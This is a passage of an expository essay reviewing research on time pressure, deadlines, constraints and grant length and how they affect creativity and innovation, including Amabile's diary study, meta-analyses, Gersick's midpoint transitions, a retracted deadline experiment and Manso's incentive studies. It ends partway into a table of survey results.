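The best-known of these studies, *Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002), followed 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies in chemicals, high technology and consumer products. Senior managers had chosen projects where they thought creativity was both possible and desirable.

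Employees filled in a short questionnaire at the end of each workday for as long as the project lasted. They rated the day's time pressure from 1 to 7, rated how creative their work had been, and described one event that stood out. They returned 75% of the questionnaires, for a total of 9,134 entries.

The researchers then read each description for signs of creative thinking. They counted brainstorming, discoveries, new ideas and flexible thinking, but also learning, insight, remembering and focused concentration. Even with this broad definition, only about 5% of entries qualified. The measure doesn't show whether the ideas were good.

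Creative thinking became less likely as pressure rose, and the drop was steepest at the top of the scale. On days that employees rated 7, the highest rating, they were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days. For example, if 5% of entries on other days showed creative thinking, 2.75% would on days rated 7.

Creative thinking was also less common on the two days after a high-pressure day. Teams that felt more pressed in the first week showed less creative thinking in the first half of the project, which lasted between three weeks and four months. Greater pressure at the midpoint predicted less creative thinking in the second half.

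The diary format may explain part of the same-day result. Employees described only one event, and someone having a hectic day is more likely to describe a crisis instead of a small insight. This explains the drop on later days less well, though hectic days often follow one another.

Amabile and colleagues write that time pressure causes people to think less creatively, but also that further research is needed to establish causation. The second statement is safer, because other factors could explain the link. For example, a technical failure can leave a team short of time and also fill its days with repairs. Pressure also rose as deadlines approached, when a team may have less need for new ideas. The first-week result is harder to explain this way, because the deadline was still far off.

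Employees rated their work as more creative on high-pressure days, though their descriptions of those days showed less creative thinking. They may have mistaken getting a lot done for being creative, or their ratings may have reflected small, clever fixes that they didn't think worth describing. Either way, people's feeling that they do their best work under pressure is weak evidence that they do.

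Harvard Gazette's profile *HBS’s Teresa Amabile ‘tracks creativity in the wild’* (2005) describes Amabile's view that an overdue report would not be more innovative if it were suddenly due by the end of the week. But the diaries show that some employees did think creatively under extreme pressure.

### Days on a mission and days on a treadmill

To find out how those days differed, the researchers sorted entries by pressure and by whether they showed creative thinking. They read 100 entries from each of the four resulting groups and named each group.

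| | Creative thinking | No creative thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Very high pressure | On a mission: long stretches on one activity, few interruptions, work that felt important and urgent | On a treadmill: many activities, group meetings, last-minute changes, work that didn't feel important |
| Very low pressure | On an expedition: exploring and generating ideas, often with one other person | On autopilot: routine work, group meetings, little encouragement from top management to be creative |

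On a typical mission day, one employee learned that a product's drop test had gone wrong and that the team urgently needed padding. The employee remembered that the company was about to write off $10 million of obsolete cushioning, and suggested using that. Another employee found a fault in some firmware after the phone stopped ringing.

In both cases, someone else or the situation had already set the problem. On expedition days, employees spent more time exploring and generating ideas than identifying problems to solve. Choosing a research direction seems closer to an expedition, so a scientist can't assume a sense of mission will help her choose one, even if it helps her fix a broken experiment.

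Employees on treadmill days reported more extreme pressure than those on mission days, but didn't work longer hours. Interruptions may therefore make people feel short of time as well as make it harder to think. If so, a manager could reduce the pressure by cancelling meetings, without moving the deadline.

The researchers found these patterns after they had sorted the diary entries, and did not test them on new ones. Comparing groups of entries on many features at once is likely to turn up some differences that are due to chance. The patterns therefore don't establish that time pressure does no harm to people who believe in their work and can concentrate on it.

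The link between focus and creativity is also partly built into the measure. Focused concentration counted as creative thinking, so a day of quiet, concentrated work could be classed as creative even if it produced no new idea. People's sense that their work was important may have followed from success, since someone who has just solved a problem probably finds the work more meaningful that evening. Protecting people from interruptions is still sensible, but the diaries don't show how much it would help creativity.

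### An inverted U, a straight line and a J

Later studies reached different conclusions. In 2006, Markus Baer and Greg Oldham reported an inverted U, with creativity highest at intermediate levels of pressure, among employees who were both open to new experiences and supported in being creative at work. In 2010, Sandra Ohly and Charlotte Fritz found that more pressure went with more creativity, apparently because employees saw the pressure as a challenge. Zhang and colleagues cite both studies to show how much the findings conflict.

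An inverted-U relationship between time pressure and creativity could in principle explain the conflicting findings. Suppose creativity peaks when pressure is at 4 on a seven-point scale. A study of employees who mostly score below 4 will find that pressure helps, and one of employees who mostly score above 4 will find that it hurts. If this were the main reason for the conflict, studies of employees under more pressure should tend to find more negative effects.

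One meta-analysis of 50 results found the reverse, a J shape in which innovation hardly changed at low levels of pressure but rose at medium and high levels. The evidence for this shape was that correlations between pressure and innovation were more positive in studies with higher average pressure.

This is weak evidence for a J-shaped relationship. The trend was barely significant, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.431, and the studies with busier employees may have covered different industries or used different measures. Several pairs of results have the same sample size, average pressure and reliability, so they seem to come from the same people. In one such pair, with a sample of 258 employees, pressure correlated at 0.47 with one measure of innovation and −0.24 with another. A follow-up survey of 645 employees also found a J, but they rated their own innovation.

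### What an average near zero can hide

Yuan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.03 between time pressure and innovation across 14,694 people, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.10. This makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely, at least on the measures these studies used.

But the interval describes only the average, and individual workplaces can be far from it. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the correlations vary with a standard deviation of 0.23. If they follow a bell curve, the correlation would be above 0.2 in about 23% of settings and below −0.2 in about 16%. Deadlines could therefore matter a good deal in a particular firm even though the average correlation is close to zero.

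| Studies | Samples | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies of individuals | 44 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Low dependence on teammates | 21 | −0.10 | −0.20 to −0.003 |
| High dependence on teammates | 23 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Someone else rated innovation | 14 | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Employees rated their own innovation | 30 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
| Studies of whole teams | 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |

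Time pressure was associated with slightly more innovation where employees depend heavily on their teammates, and slightly less where they depend on them little. This was the clearest difference between groups, and the two averages almost cancel out when weighted by the number of people.

A shared deadline may give teammates a reason to help each other and pass on what they know, while someone who works alone simply has less time. This seems to conflict with the diary study, where creative thinking under pressure happened mostly when people worked alone or with one other person. Both can be true if teammates help most by answering a question or finishing their own part, and least by holding meetings. Jobs with a lot of teamwork may also differ in some other way, such as being more common in product development.

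Pressure can also have opposite effects on the same person. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, surveyed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors in three rounds. Employees under more pressure were more burned out, which was associated with lower creativity. They also did more job crafting (changing their own tasks and ways of working), which was associated with higher creativity.

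Suppose one extra point of pressure raises burnout by 0.5 points, and each point of burnout lowers creativity by 0.3, for a loss of 0.15. If the same pressure raises job crafting (changes people make to how they work) by 0.4 points, and each point of crafting raises creativity by 0.4, creativity goes up by 0.16. The total effect is a gain of 0.01, so a survey that measured only pressure and creativity would show almost no relationship between them. Yet the pressure could raise creativity more if a manager prevented the burnout and left people free to change how they work.

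### Challenges and hindrances

Many researchers explain the conflicting results by dividing sources of stress into two kinds. Challenge stressors are demands that people can benefit from meeting, such as a complex job. Hindrance stressors, such as unclear responsibilities or the fear of losing a job, get in people's way and offer them little in return. Researchers usually count time pressure as a challenge stressor.

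Wang, Lan and Li's (2022) meta-analysis, *Challenge-hindrance stressors and innovation*, tested the distinction. Challenge stressors had an average correlation of 0.21 with innovation across 122 samples, and hindrance stressors averaged −0.12 across 84. The distinction therefore seems useful in general, but it doesn't work for time pressure.

| Stressor | Usual classification | Samples | Correlation with innovation | 95% interval |
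|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job complexity | Challenge | 21 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Disagreement about tasks | Challenge | 6 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Time pressure | Challenge | 18 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| Workload | Challenge | 7 | −0.01 | −0.19 to 0.18 |
| Unclear or conflicting roles | Hindrance | 12 | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 |
| Job insecurity | Hindrance | 17 | −0.09 | −0.23 to 0.04 |

On average, having too much to do or too little time was not correlated with innovation. The two positive correlations were with complex work and with disagreement about how to do the work. Complex work may give people more room to be creative, but firms may also assign it to their most creative employees. So if a scientist finds a hard problem with a tight deadline stimulating, that may be due more to the difficulty than to the deadline.

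The figure of 0.01 looks like confirmation of Yuan and colleagues' 0.03, but the two meta-analyses share many of the same studies.

### Who rates creativity, and when

Most of these studies rely on questionnaires, which can make pressure and creativity appear related when they aren't. Suppose some employees tend to give high ratings and score both their pressure and their creativity at 6, while more cautious colleagues score both at 4. The two ratings will be correlated even if pressure has no effect on creativity. People who see themselves as busy and inventive may also rate both highly.

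Studies probably overstate the link between challenge stressors and innovation when employees rate themselves or when researchers measure everything at once. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 when employees rated their own innovation, but 0.12 when supervisors rated it. The correlation was also 0.22 when researchers measured everything at once, but 0.08 when they spread the measurements over time. The overall correlation of 0.21 is therefore probably too high. For hindrance stressors, timing made hardly any difference (−0.10 and −0.12).

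Yuan and colleagues found that time pressure was, on average, related to slightly higher creativity when employees rated themselves and slightly lower creativity when others rated them. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the diary study, where employees rated themselves as more creative when pressure was higher while their descriptions showed less creative thinking.

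Supervisors can be biased too, and a gap of a few weeks between surveys doesn't remove lasting differences between people. For example, an employee's confidence may make him feel less time pressure in March and also help him impress his supervisor in April.

### Radical and incremental creativity

Zhang and colleagues think earlier results conflict partly because researchers did not separate radical from incremental creativity. A busy engineer might find a quicker way to run a standard test but never hear of a new method that would make the test unnecessary.

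Zhang and colleagues expected the difference to come from where people look for knowledge. Looking outside the organisation takes time, and it is hard to know in advance whether anything useful will turn up. If hurried people concentrate on finishing the task, as in the attentional focus model, this search should be one of the first things they give up. Asking a colleague is quicker and more likely to help with the task at hand. People with no deadline may not bother to ask, and people with a very tight one may not have time, so the researchers expected searches within the organisation to peak at moderate pressure.

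The researchers surveyed 203 employees in China who worked for 41 supervisors, each in a different organisation. The employees worked in fields such as software, telecommunications, architectural design and power generation. In the first survey, they reported their time pressure and how they planned their work. Fifteen days later, they reported how often they looked for ideas and expertise inside and outside the organisation. After another fifteen days, the supervisors rated each employee's radical and incremental creativity.

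Employees under more pressure searched less outside the organisation (a correlation of −0.26), and those who searched less outside received lower ratings for radical creativity. Zhang and colleagues multiplied two slopes to estimate how much of the link between pressure and radical creativity outside search accounts for. After they adjusted for other differences between employees, each extra point of pressure went with 0.17 points less outside search, and each extra point of outside search went with 0.28 points more radical creativity. The product is about −0.05, and their own estimate, from repeated resampling of the data, was −0.04 (95% interval −0.11 to −0.01).

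The indirect effect through outside search is small. An employee who scored three points higher on the pressure scale would score only about 0.12 points lower on radical creativity through this path, on a scale from 1 to 7. Pressure also had a direct link with radical creativity of −0.19 per point, so outside search accounts for only about a sixth of the total. Burnout or having less time to think might explain some of the rest, but the study did not test these explanations.

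Time pressure had an inverted-U relationship with incremental creativity through inside search, which was most common when pressure was 0.38 standard deviations above average. Each additional point of inside search was associated with 0.40 points more incremental creativity. Outside search had no clear link with incremental creativity, and inside search had no clear link with radical creativity once the analysis included both types of search.

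The rising half of the inverted U has better support than the falling half. Among employees with below-average pressure, those with a little more did better. The fall was clear only at two standard deviations above average, and if pressure follows a bell curve, only about five of the 203 employees would be under that much pressure. Fitting this type of curve can also make a relationship that rises and then levels off look like an inverted U. Zhang and colleagues could check for this by fitting a separate line to the employees above the peak.

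If time pressure affects the two kinds of creativity differently, two careful studies of it could easily disagree, because supervisors may mean different things when they score employees on a general creativity scale. A supervisor whose department depends on small improvements may rate moderately busy staff as the most creative, while one who wants new products may give higher ratings to staff with time to spare.

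### Planning ahead as a buffer

Pressure went with less outside search mainly among employees who did little long-range planning. For them, each extra point of pressure went with 0.26 points less outside search. The figure was 0.03 for employees who did a lot of long-range planning, which is not significantly different from zero. Long-range planning was measured with questions about, for instance, whether employees had goals for the whole quarter and regularly reviewed their work notes.

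Time pressure's indirect effect on radical creativity was −0.08 among employees who did little long-range planning and only −0.01 among those who did a lot. Such planning also weakened the direct link between pressure and radical creativity. Planning each day in advance and listing daily tasks did not protect outside search from time pressure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with long-term goals keep looking outside because they can see a later use for what they find. For example, an engineer who plans to redesign a product in the autumn has a reason to visit a trade fair in June, even if she has a report due that week. If she planned only the current day, she might spend all of it on the report.

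A team leader may be able to do some of this planning for others. *Temporal leadership* means helping a team schedule its work and manage deadlines. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, a field study of 111 project teams, found that the link between time pressure and performance depended on how strong this leadership was. The study measured team performance, which may have little to do with creativity.

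Zhang and colleagues did not assign anyone to plan or to work under pressure, so they can't rule out other reasons for the pattern, and it is too early to tell hurried employees that quarterly goals will restore their creativity. People with predictable jobs may find it easier both to plan a quarter and to keep an afternoon free for a conference. Employees who are good at their work may have time left over for both. The analysis adjusted for education, years in the organisation, industry, job complexity, motivation and a few other traits, but it could not adjust for every difference between employees.

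Creativity could also affect time pressure. A supervisor who thinks an employee is creative may give her fewer routine tasks, which would lower her pressure. Zhang and colleagues measured pressure before creativity, but they measured creativity only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether the hurried employees became less creative or had been less creative all along.

An experiment could settle some of this. An employer could ask a random half of its staff to set quarterly goals and review them monthly, then count how often people in each half contacted experts outside the firm. Randomly assigning people to months of time pressure would be harder and less kind, but an employer that already planned to relax its deadlines could do so first for randomly chosen teams.

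Even if planning does protect outside search, it may help people less if they doubt they will have time to use what they find. The planners in this study could reasonably expect their jobs to exist the next year. A researcher with a short horizon has less reason to look for a method that takes two years to learn, however carefully she plans.

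## When deadlines and limits help

Quarterly goal reviews give an employee a regular occasion to ask whether to change course, and a project deadline can prompt a whole team to ask the same question. Other kinds of limits sometimes lead people to more inventive solutions, and some teams build a working device in a weekend. These successes have different causes, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. The most famous experiment on the benefits of deadlines also turned out to rest on false data.

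### Changing course halfway

Gersick (1988), in *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, followed eight real teams from their first meeting to their last. They had between seven days and six months for their projects. Each team settled on an approach at its first meeting, usually without discussing alternatives, and kept to it for half of its time before changing course. This differs from the fixed series of stages that textbooks used to describe, in which a project team starts by getting its bearings.

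| Team | Time allowed | First half | Around the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three management students | 11 days | Planned a client's growth, although their professor had set an organisational design problem | On day 6, revised the plan to cover organisational design |
| Four bank executives | 34 days | Listed open questions about a new type of account | On day 17, finished the basic design in about two hours |
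| Five hospital administrators | 12 weeks | Suggested and rejected ideas for a management retreat | In week 6, outlined the whole programme |

With half the time left, the change came too early to be a panic, and the team could still carry out a new plan. The midpoint also makes it easy to judge whether the current approach will work, because the team has as much time left as it has used. The hospital administrators had decided almost nothing about the retreat in six weeks, so they could expect little from another six weeks of the same. At the bank, one executive opened the third meeting by worrying that the team could keep exploring the regulations and then get stuck near the end.

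The teams also drew more on outsiders at this point. The students began to take their professor's advice. The bankers had kept other staff out of their meetings, but now invited two experts on the bank's computer systems. The hospital team had at first opposed an outside facilitator, but later hired a consultant. By contrast, the hurried employees in Zhang and colleagues' survey searched less outside their organisations. Gersick's teams sped up just before their deadlines, but they spent those last meetings finishing and editing.

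Gersick later gave eight laboratory groups an hour to write a radio commercial, and they too changed approach about halfway through. In *Watching the clock*, Waller, Zellmer-Bruhn and Giambatista (2002) studied 38 more groups and changed the deadline for some of them partway through. The groups paid steadily more attention to time as the deadline approached, with no jump at the midpoint. They still moved to a new part of the task at or near the midpoint, so the shift doesn't seem to require a sudden sense of alarm.

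Okhuysen and Waller (2002), in *Focusing on midpoint transitions*, instead treat pacing by the clock as a light structure that gives a group an occasion to stop, evaluate its work and think of other ways to do it. If they are right, the midpoint matters because people pause there, and a pause at another time might work as well.

It is less clear how much the deadline itself contributed. Gersick had no comparison teams without deadlines. The bank team met only four times, so one of its meetings was likely to fall near the middle whatever the team did. The students changed their plan just after a class in which the professor discussed the topic, and they might have done the same if that class had come on day 3. Gersick also developed the theory from the first four teams and judged for herself whether the next four fitted it.

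Psych Safety's *Time and Transition in Work Teams* notes another objection, made by Seers and Woodruff in 1997, that the pattern reflects how people pace a task under a deadline rather than how groups develop. This is a problem for a theory of groups, but it makes the finding more relevant to a single researcher, who may pace her work the same way.

A change of course doesn't guarantee a good result. A team of psychiatrists and social workers was still divided at its midpoint, so its leader picked one of the plans, gave the task to others and dissolved the team. The other teams finished their assigned work, such as a case analysis or a design for a new bank account. Some of this work required new ideas, but Gersick did not measure how original the ideas were. Her study shows that people with a known deadline and enough time can drop an approach that isn't working.

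### Deadlines as a cure for delay

Teachers and managers often split a large job into parts with separate deadlines so that people don't leave it all to the last week. For more than twenty years, the standard evidence for this was *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one of its experiments, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts. A third had a deadline each week, a third chose their own deadlines, and a third could submit everything on the last day. The students with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for those with only a final deadline. Those who chose their own came in between.

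The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, had found, among other oddities in the data file, that 18 of the 20 students with only a final deadline exactly matched another student in the number of errors they found in each of the three texts. The reported effect was also larger, in standard deviations, than the difference in height between men and women. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up, but did not say who.

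The paper's other main study compared two sections of a course and reported that, in the section where students chose their own deadlines, those who spread them out got better grades. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the same team recalculated the grades and found that 13 of the 49 final grades in that section didn't match their components. Twelve of the 13 differences favoured the paper's hypothesis, and without them the result disappeared.

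Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, found this evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely said in a video that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

The proofreading result would be in doubt even without the retraction. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 participants, paying them 20 cents for each error found and fining them $2 for each day late. The type of deadline made no significant difference to the number of errors found, the days late or the money earned. Fewer than half of the participants submitted all three texts. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted slightly more texts than the others, but the equivalent group submitted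 slightly fewer in an earlier run with 120 people, described in a 2024 draft of the paper.

These results rule out a benefit anywhere near as large as the original one, but a small benefit is still possible. With about 41 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two groups, and would often have missed a smaller one.

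Two other experiments found that deadlines did harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues, in which people earned $95 if they studied for 75 hours in a set place over five weeks. Over 60% succeeded when they could arrange the hours freely, but only about 40% succeeded when they also had to complete about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Someone who studied for 5 hours in a busy first week and 20 in the second would be ahead of schedule overall but would have missed the first week's target.

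In the other study, from 2020, Bisin and Hyndman gave people all-or-nothing tasks and accepted no late work. People with deadlines finished fewer tasks. They tended to put off the work until shortly before the deadline and then found it harder than they had expected.

The replication independently supports one finding from the retracted paper, that people want deadlines. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines for themselves did so, on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the final date. They risked fines and gained nothing except the pressure to start. Many researchers probably feel the same need, but wanting deadlines is not evidence that they work.

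Hyndman and Bisin found that intermediate deadlines led people to finish tasks earlier, without improving their overall performance. Finishing earlier could still be useful when someone else is waiting for the first part. For example, a student who has to show her supervisor a rough chapter in March may learn then that her question is badly posed. The proofreading experiment couldn't have detected this benefit, because participants got no such feedback between texts.

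### What an extra day is worth

More time is valuable because a person can wait for a better moment to do the work. Hyndman and Bisin call this the option value of a later date. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a person, minus either 4 or 9 for the effort, with equal chances each day, depending on what else comes up. If she has only one day, she does the task either way and gains 3.5 on average. If she has two days and the effort is 9 on the first, she should wait, because doing the task then gains her 1 and waiting gains her 3.5 on average. The second day raises her average gain to 4.75.

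This assumes she remembers the task. Suppose that whenever she puts it off, she has an 80% chance of forgetting it for good. If she doesn't allow for this, she finishes the task only 60% of the time and gains 3.35 on average, so she would have been better off with the shorter deadline.

If the chance of forgetting is 50%, she finishes the task 75% of the time, compared with 100% under the one-day deadline, but her average gain is 3.875 instead of 3.5. A manager who looked only at the completion rate would conclude that the extra day had done harm. Research has many tasks like this, such as a speculative experiment that is worth running in a quiet week but not a busy one, so a deadline that makes people finish more of them isn't necessarily an improvement.

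An experiment with mailed surveys fits the idea that long deadlines invite forgetting. Lab Manager's *What Deadline Length Is Best for Avoiding Procrastination and Completing Tasks?* reports that people often replied quickly when they had a week or no deadline, while a one-month deadline seemed to make people feel they could put it off. The letter with no deadline got the most replies. So the short deadline may have helped because, like having no deadline, it didn't suggest that the survey could wait.

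A long deadline can also make a task look harder, as it did in Zhu's experiments on planning a party or retirement. Zhu and two co-authors call this the mere deadline effect. It contrasts with the common intuition that more time makes a task easier by allowing more flexibility (Medical Xpress, 2018).

The mere deadline effect can help or harm. Someone who thinks a task is hard may set aside more hours for it, which helps if the task needs them, or she may decide she can't spare the hours and put it off or give up. A shorter deadline avoids the second problem but could lead her to underestimate a demanding task. In these experiments, the shorter deadline helped people avoid overestimating the difficulty of an ordinary errand, and they weren't trying to come up with anything new.

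How soon people start a task can depend on the date of the deadline as well as on how much time they have. In an experiment described by PsyPost, people had the same amount of time to open an account, but more of them opened it immediately when the deadline was in December than when it was in January. They seem to have treated a deadline in the same year as part of the present. The choice of date can therefore make a task feel more immediate without leaving people less time for it, though opening an account is not a creative task.

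### Limits on materials and results

In *Creativity and Innovation Under Constraints*, Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019) reviewed 145 empirical studies and divided constraints into limits on inputs (such as time, money and materials), on the process and on the output. They argue that moderate constraints tend to help creativity and innovation, while severe ones tend to harm them. People with no constraints tend to take their first idea, but a constraint can rule that idea out and make them look further.

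For example, someone asked to design a chair will probably think of four legs, a seat and a back. If the chair must be made from a single sheet of cardboard, that design no longer works, and she has to think about folding. The requirement directs her search to a part of the problem she would otherwise have ignored. A five-minute limit on designing an ordinary chair would not redirect her search, because the familiar design is also the quickest. Evidence that constraints help is therefore weak support for time limits, even though the review counts time limits as constraints.

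In one experiment from Mehta and Zhu's *Creating When You Have Less* (2016), participants wrote about growing up with either scarce or abundant resources and then suggested how a university could use leftover sheets of bubble wrap. Judges rated the ideas of those who had written about scarcity as more creative. Mehta and Zhu think scarcity makes people look past a product's usual purpose, as people must do with the box of tacks in Duncker's candle problem.

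The participants in this experiment only thought about scarcity for a few minutes, and none of them was short of time. Experiments of this type did badly in O'Donnell and colleagues' audit, so the effect on creativity needs better evidence before anyone relies on it. The participants also found new uses for an existing product, which is closer to incremental than to radical creativity. A laboratory that can't afford a new microscope may find a clever use for its old one, but its members won't necessarily question whether microscopy is the right approach.

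### Building a device in three days

Hackathons, where teams try to build something in a few days, come closest to showing that people can invent under a severe shortage of time. *Minimal and Adaptive Coordination* (Lifshitz-Assaf, Lebovitz and Zalmanson, 2021) followed 13 projects at assistive technology hackathons, which gave teams 72 hours to make devices for people with disabilities. Some teams produced a working device and others did not.

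Some teams tried to compress the normal process of product development into three days, with assigned roles, planned stages and a schedule. These teams struggled and did not produce working devices. The successful teams agreed on little more than what they wanted to build, started on it, and adjusted to each other as problems came up.

This makes sense if detailed plans go out of date quickly. Suppose a team divides 72 hours into twelve steps of six hours each. If the second step takes twelve hours, the team has to reschedule the other ten, and it may have to do so again later that day. A week of planning takes up about 1% of a two-year project and can prevent months of wasted work, whereas four hours of planning takes up over 5% of a 72-hour hackathon and produces a plan that may last only a few hours.

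The study covered only 13 projects and had no random assignment, so coordination may not have made the difference. A team with a simpler device or more experienced builders needs less planning and is also more likely to finish. Problems may also have led some teams to hold more meetings, rather than the meetings causing the problems. The study is better evidence that extreme deadlines don't always prevent invention than it is for any particular way of organising a team.

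It is also easy to overestimate what the teams did in three days. Finding a problem worth solving can take up most of a research career, but the teams started with a known need. They used existing tools and parts, and could test whether the device worked before they went home. A working prototype for one person may be both new and useful, but it is far from a product that thousands of people can buy.

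### When a shortage of time is likely to help

The hackathon teams had a clear goal, few interruptions, control over how they worked and a known end date. Some of these conditions were also present on the mission days in Amabile and colleagues' diary study, when employees could concentrate on one urgent problem. Gersick's teams had only some of them too, so good work under pressure may not need all four.

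All of her teams had a deadline and could largely choose how to work. The hospital administrators had no clear goal for the first six weeks, so a deadline can lead people to settle on one. Her teams also changed course even though they worked in separate meetings, sometimes weeks apart. Freedom from interruption may matter much more for building a device in a weekend than for deciding whether a plan makes sense.

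The experiments on intermediate deadlines give some evidence that control matters. Burger and colleagues' participants all had the same goal and end date, but those who could choose when to study were more likely to finish. No study here varied the four conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Most failures also probably went unrecorded, since few researchers write up a weekend in which a team had a clear goal and no interruptions but built nothing.

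A review date seems the easiest benefit of a deadline to reproduce, because it doesn't require anyone to hurry. The biologist with six months of funding could arrange to meet someone from another laboratory and decide then whether to keep her method. If the alternative takes five months to learn and use, she would have to switch within the first month, so a review at three months would be too late. She should therefore find out roughly how long the alternative takes before she chooses the date, so that the review leaves her enough time to switch.

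## How time horizons affect the projects scientists choose

Scientists can sometimes choose their own review dates, but more often a funder decides when they have to show results. Economists have studied how this affects scientists' willingness to try something new, and what happens when scientists race to publish or move to a new field. Much of this evidence comes from real research careers, so it is more relevant to how scientists choose a research direction than creativity tests such as listing uses for a brick. It is also harder to interpret, because funders choose which scientists to support and scientists choose their own projects.

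### Paying for late success

Suppose an employer wants someone to try a new method that will probably fail. If the employer pays by results from the first day, the employee loses money by trying it. Manso (2011) showed in *Motivating Innovation* that the best scheme tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays for later success. Under this scheme, someone who does badly at first and well afterwards earns more than someone who does the reverse.

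*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) turned this model into a game about prospecting for gold. In each of two periods, a player can stay at home or go to one of two mountains. Mountain 1 gives 100 nuggets half the time. Mountain 2 gives 100 every time if it is rich and nothing if it is poor. In one version, it has a 35% chance of being rich. A trip to Mountain 1 costs the player 0.25 nuggets, and a trip to Mountain 2 costs 0.75.

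To explore, a player tries Mountain 2 first and switches to Mountain 1 if she finds nothing. This yields an average of 102.5 nuggets (35 + 35 + 0.65 × 50), compared with 100 for two trips to Mountain 1. Whether the player gains from exploring depends on how she is paid.

| Player's pay | Average gain from exploring | Average gain from the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the gold from both periods | 9.08 | 9.50 (Mountain 1 twice) |
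| 10% of the gold from the second period only | 5.58 | 4.75 (home, then Mountain 1) |

Under the first rule, a player gets only a share of the small gain in gold but pays all of the extra cost of going to Mountain 2. Under the second rule, she has no first-period earnings to lose, and whatever she learns about Mountain 2 raises her later pay. Of the 30 players who tried both rules, 9 started with Mountain 2 under the first rule and 24 did under the second. On a fixed wage, only 3 did, and most stayed at home.

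Paying only for late results can also reduce an employer's profit. When Mountain 2 had just a 5% chance of being rich, 17 of the 30 players stayed at home in the first period. Ederer and Manso calculated that an employer would have earned more by paying for results in both periods. Tolerating failure is therefore a good policy only when the untried option is reasonably promising.

Their main experiment was closer to real work, because nobody told the participants the odds. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but only with a very different recipe.

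| Pay | Share of the first 10 periods spent away from the business district | Share of people at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 periods | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends halfway if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends | 59% | 65% |

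People on a fixed wage could experiment without losing pay, but they were less systematic about it than people whose pay depended on the last 10 periods. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful records, compared with 82% of the other group. People who earned half of all profits mostly adjusted the previous manager's recipe.

The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of paying for late success. Players could avoid an early end by staying in the business district, and many did. Compensation led players to explore more, but whether it helped them find the school is less certain. The last column leaves out players whose game ended halfway. When Ederer and Manso instead counted everyone by their location after 10 periods, the advantage of compensation over the threat alone was no longer statistically significant.

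In Manso's model, the threat of termination can help or harm exploration, because it discourages both slacking and trying new things. It probably does more harm to scientists who would work hard anyway.

The experiment tests whether pay can make people explore more, not whether people in general explore too little. Ederer and Manso put the best option somewhere other than the recommended location, so exploring well was bound to raise profits. The result held up when 70 more participants rolled a die to determine their pay scheme, so that they couldn't take the scheme as a hint about the best strategy. Of these, 69% ended at the school when only late profits counted, compared with 39% when all profits did. Huang, Jiang and Li (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered an independent replication with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the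 United States, which the registry still listed as ongoing in March 2026.

Everyone under the first three schemes also knew that they had 20 periods, so they had the same horizon and differed only in when their results began to count. A scientist with two years left who is judged only at the end may likewise explore new directions more freely than one with ten years left who is judged every six months.

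### Longer grants

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested these ideas on working scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. HHMI grants last longer and come with more money and fewer restrictions.

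According to the summary in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), HHMI scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact papers, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. The increase in both hits and failures suggests that they took more risks. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect more hits but fewer failures.

HHMI may still have picked bolder scientists. Of two scientists with equally good publication records, one can have a much more adventurous plan for the next five years. A funder would notice that difference, but statistical matching on past achievements would not account for it. The scientists in the study were also an elite group, and most already had a permanent post or could expect one.

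Even if the funding caused the difference, the comparison can't show which part of the funding did. A scientist might start on a new question because she has two extra years, because she can afford another postdoc, or because she doesn't have to justify the change to a committee. The comparison is therefore evidence that the funding package as a whole has an effect, but only weak evidence that longer grants do.

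It is hard to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size using other real grants, because longer grants are usually larger. In the records of American research universities that Myers and Tham examined, a grant that lasted one year longer was worth about $500,000 more on average, and hardly any lasted more than six years. They therefore asked professors about hypothetical grants, varying the length (2 to 10 years) and the amount ($100,000 to $2 million) independently and at random. The professors could spend the money on any research they liked, so every grant offered the same freedom.

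The 4,175 professors each chose the two most important changes that the grant would allow them to make.

| Change | Share who chose it | Effect of doubling the grant's length, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
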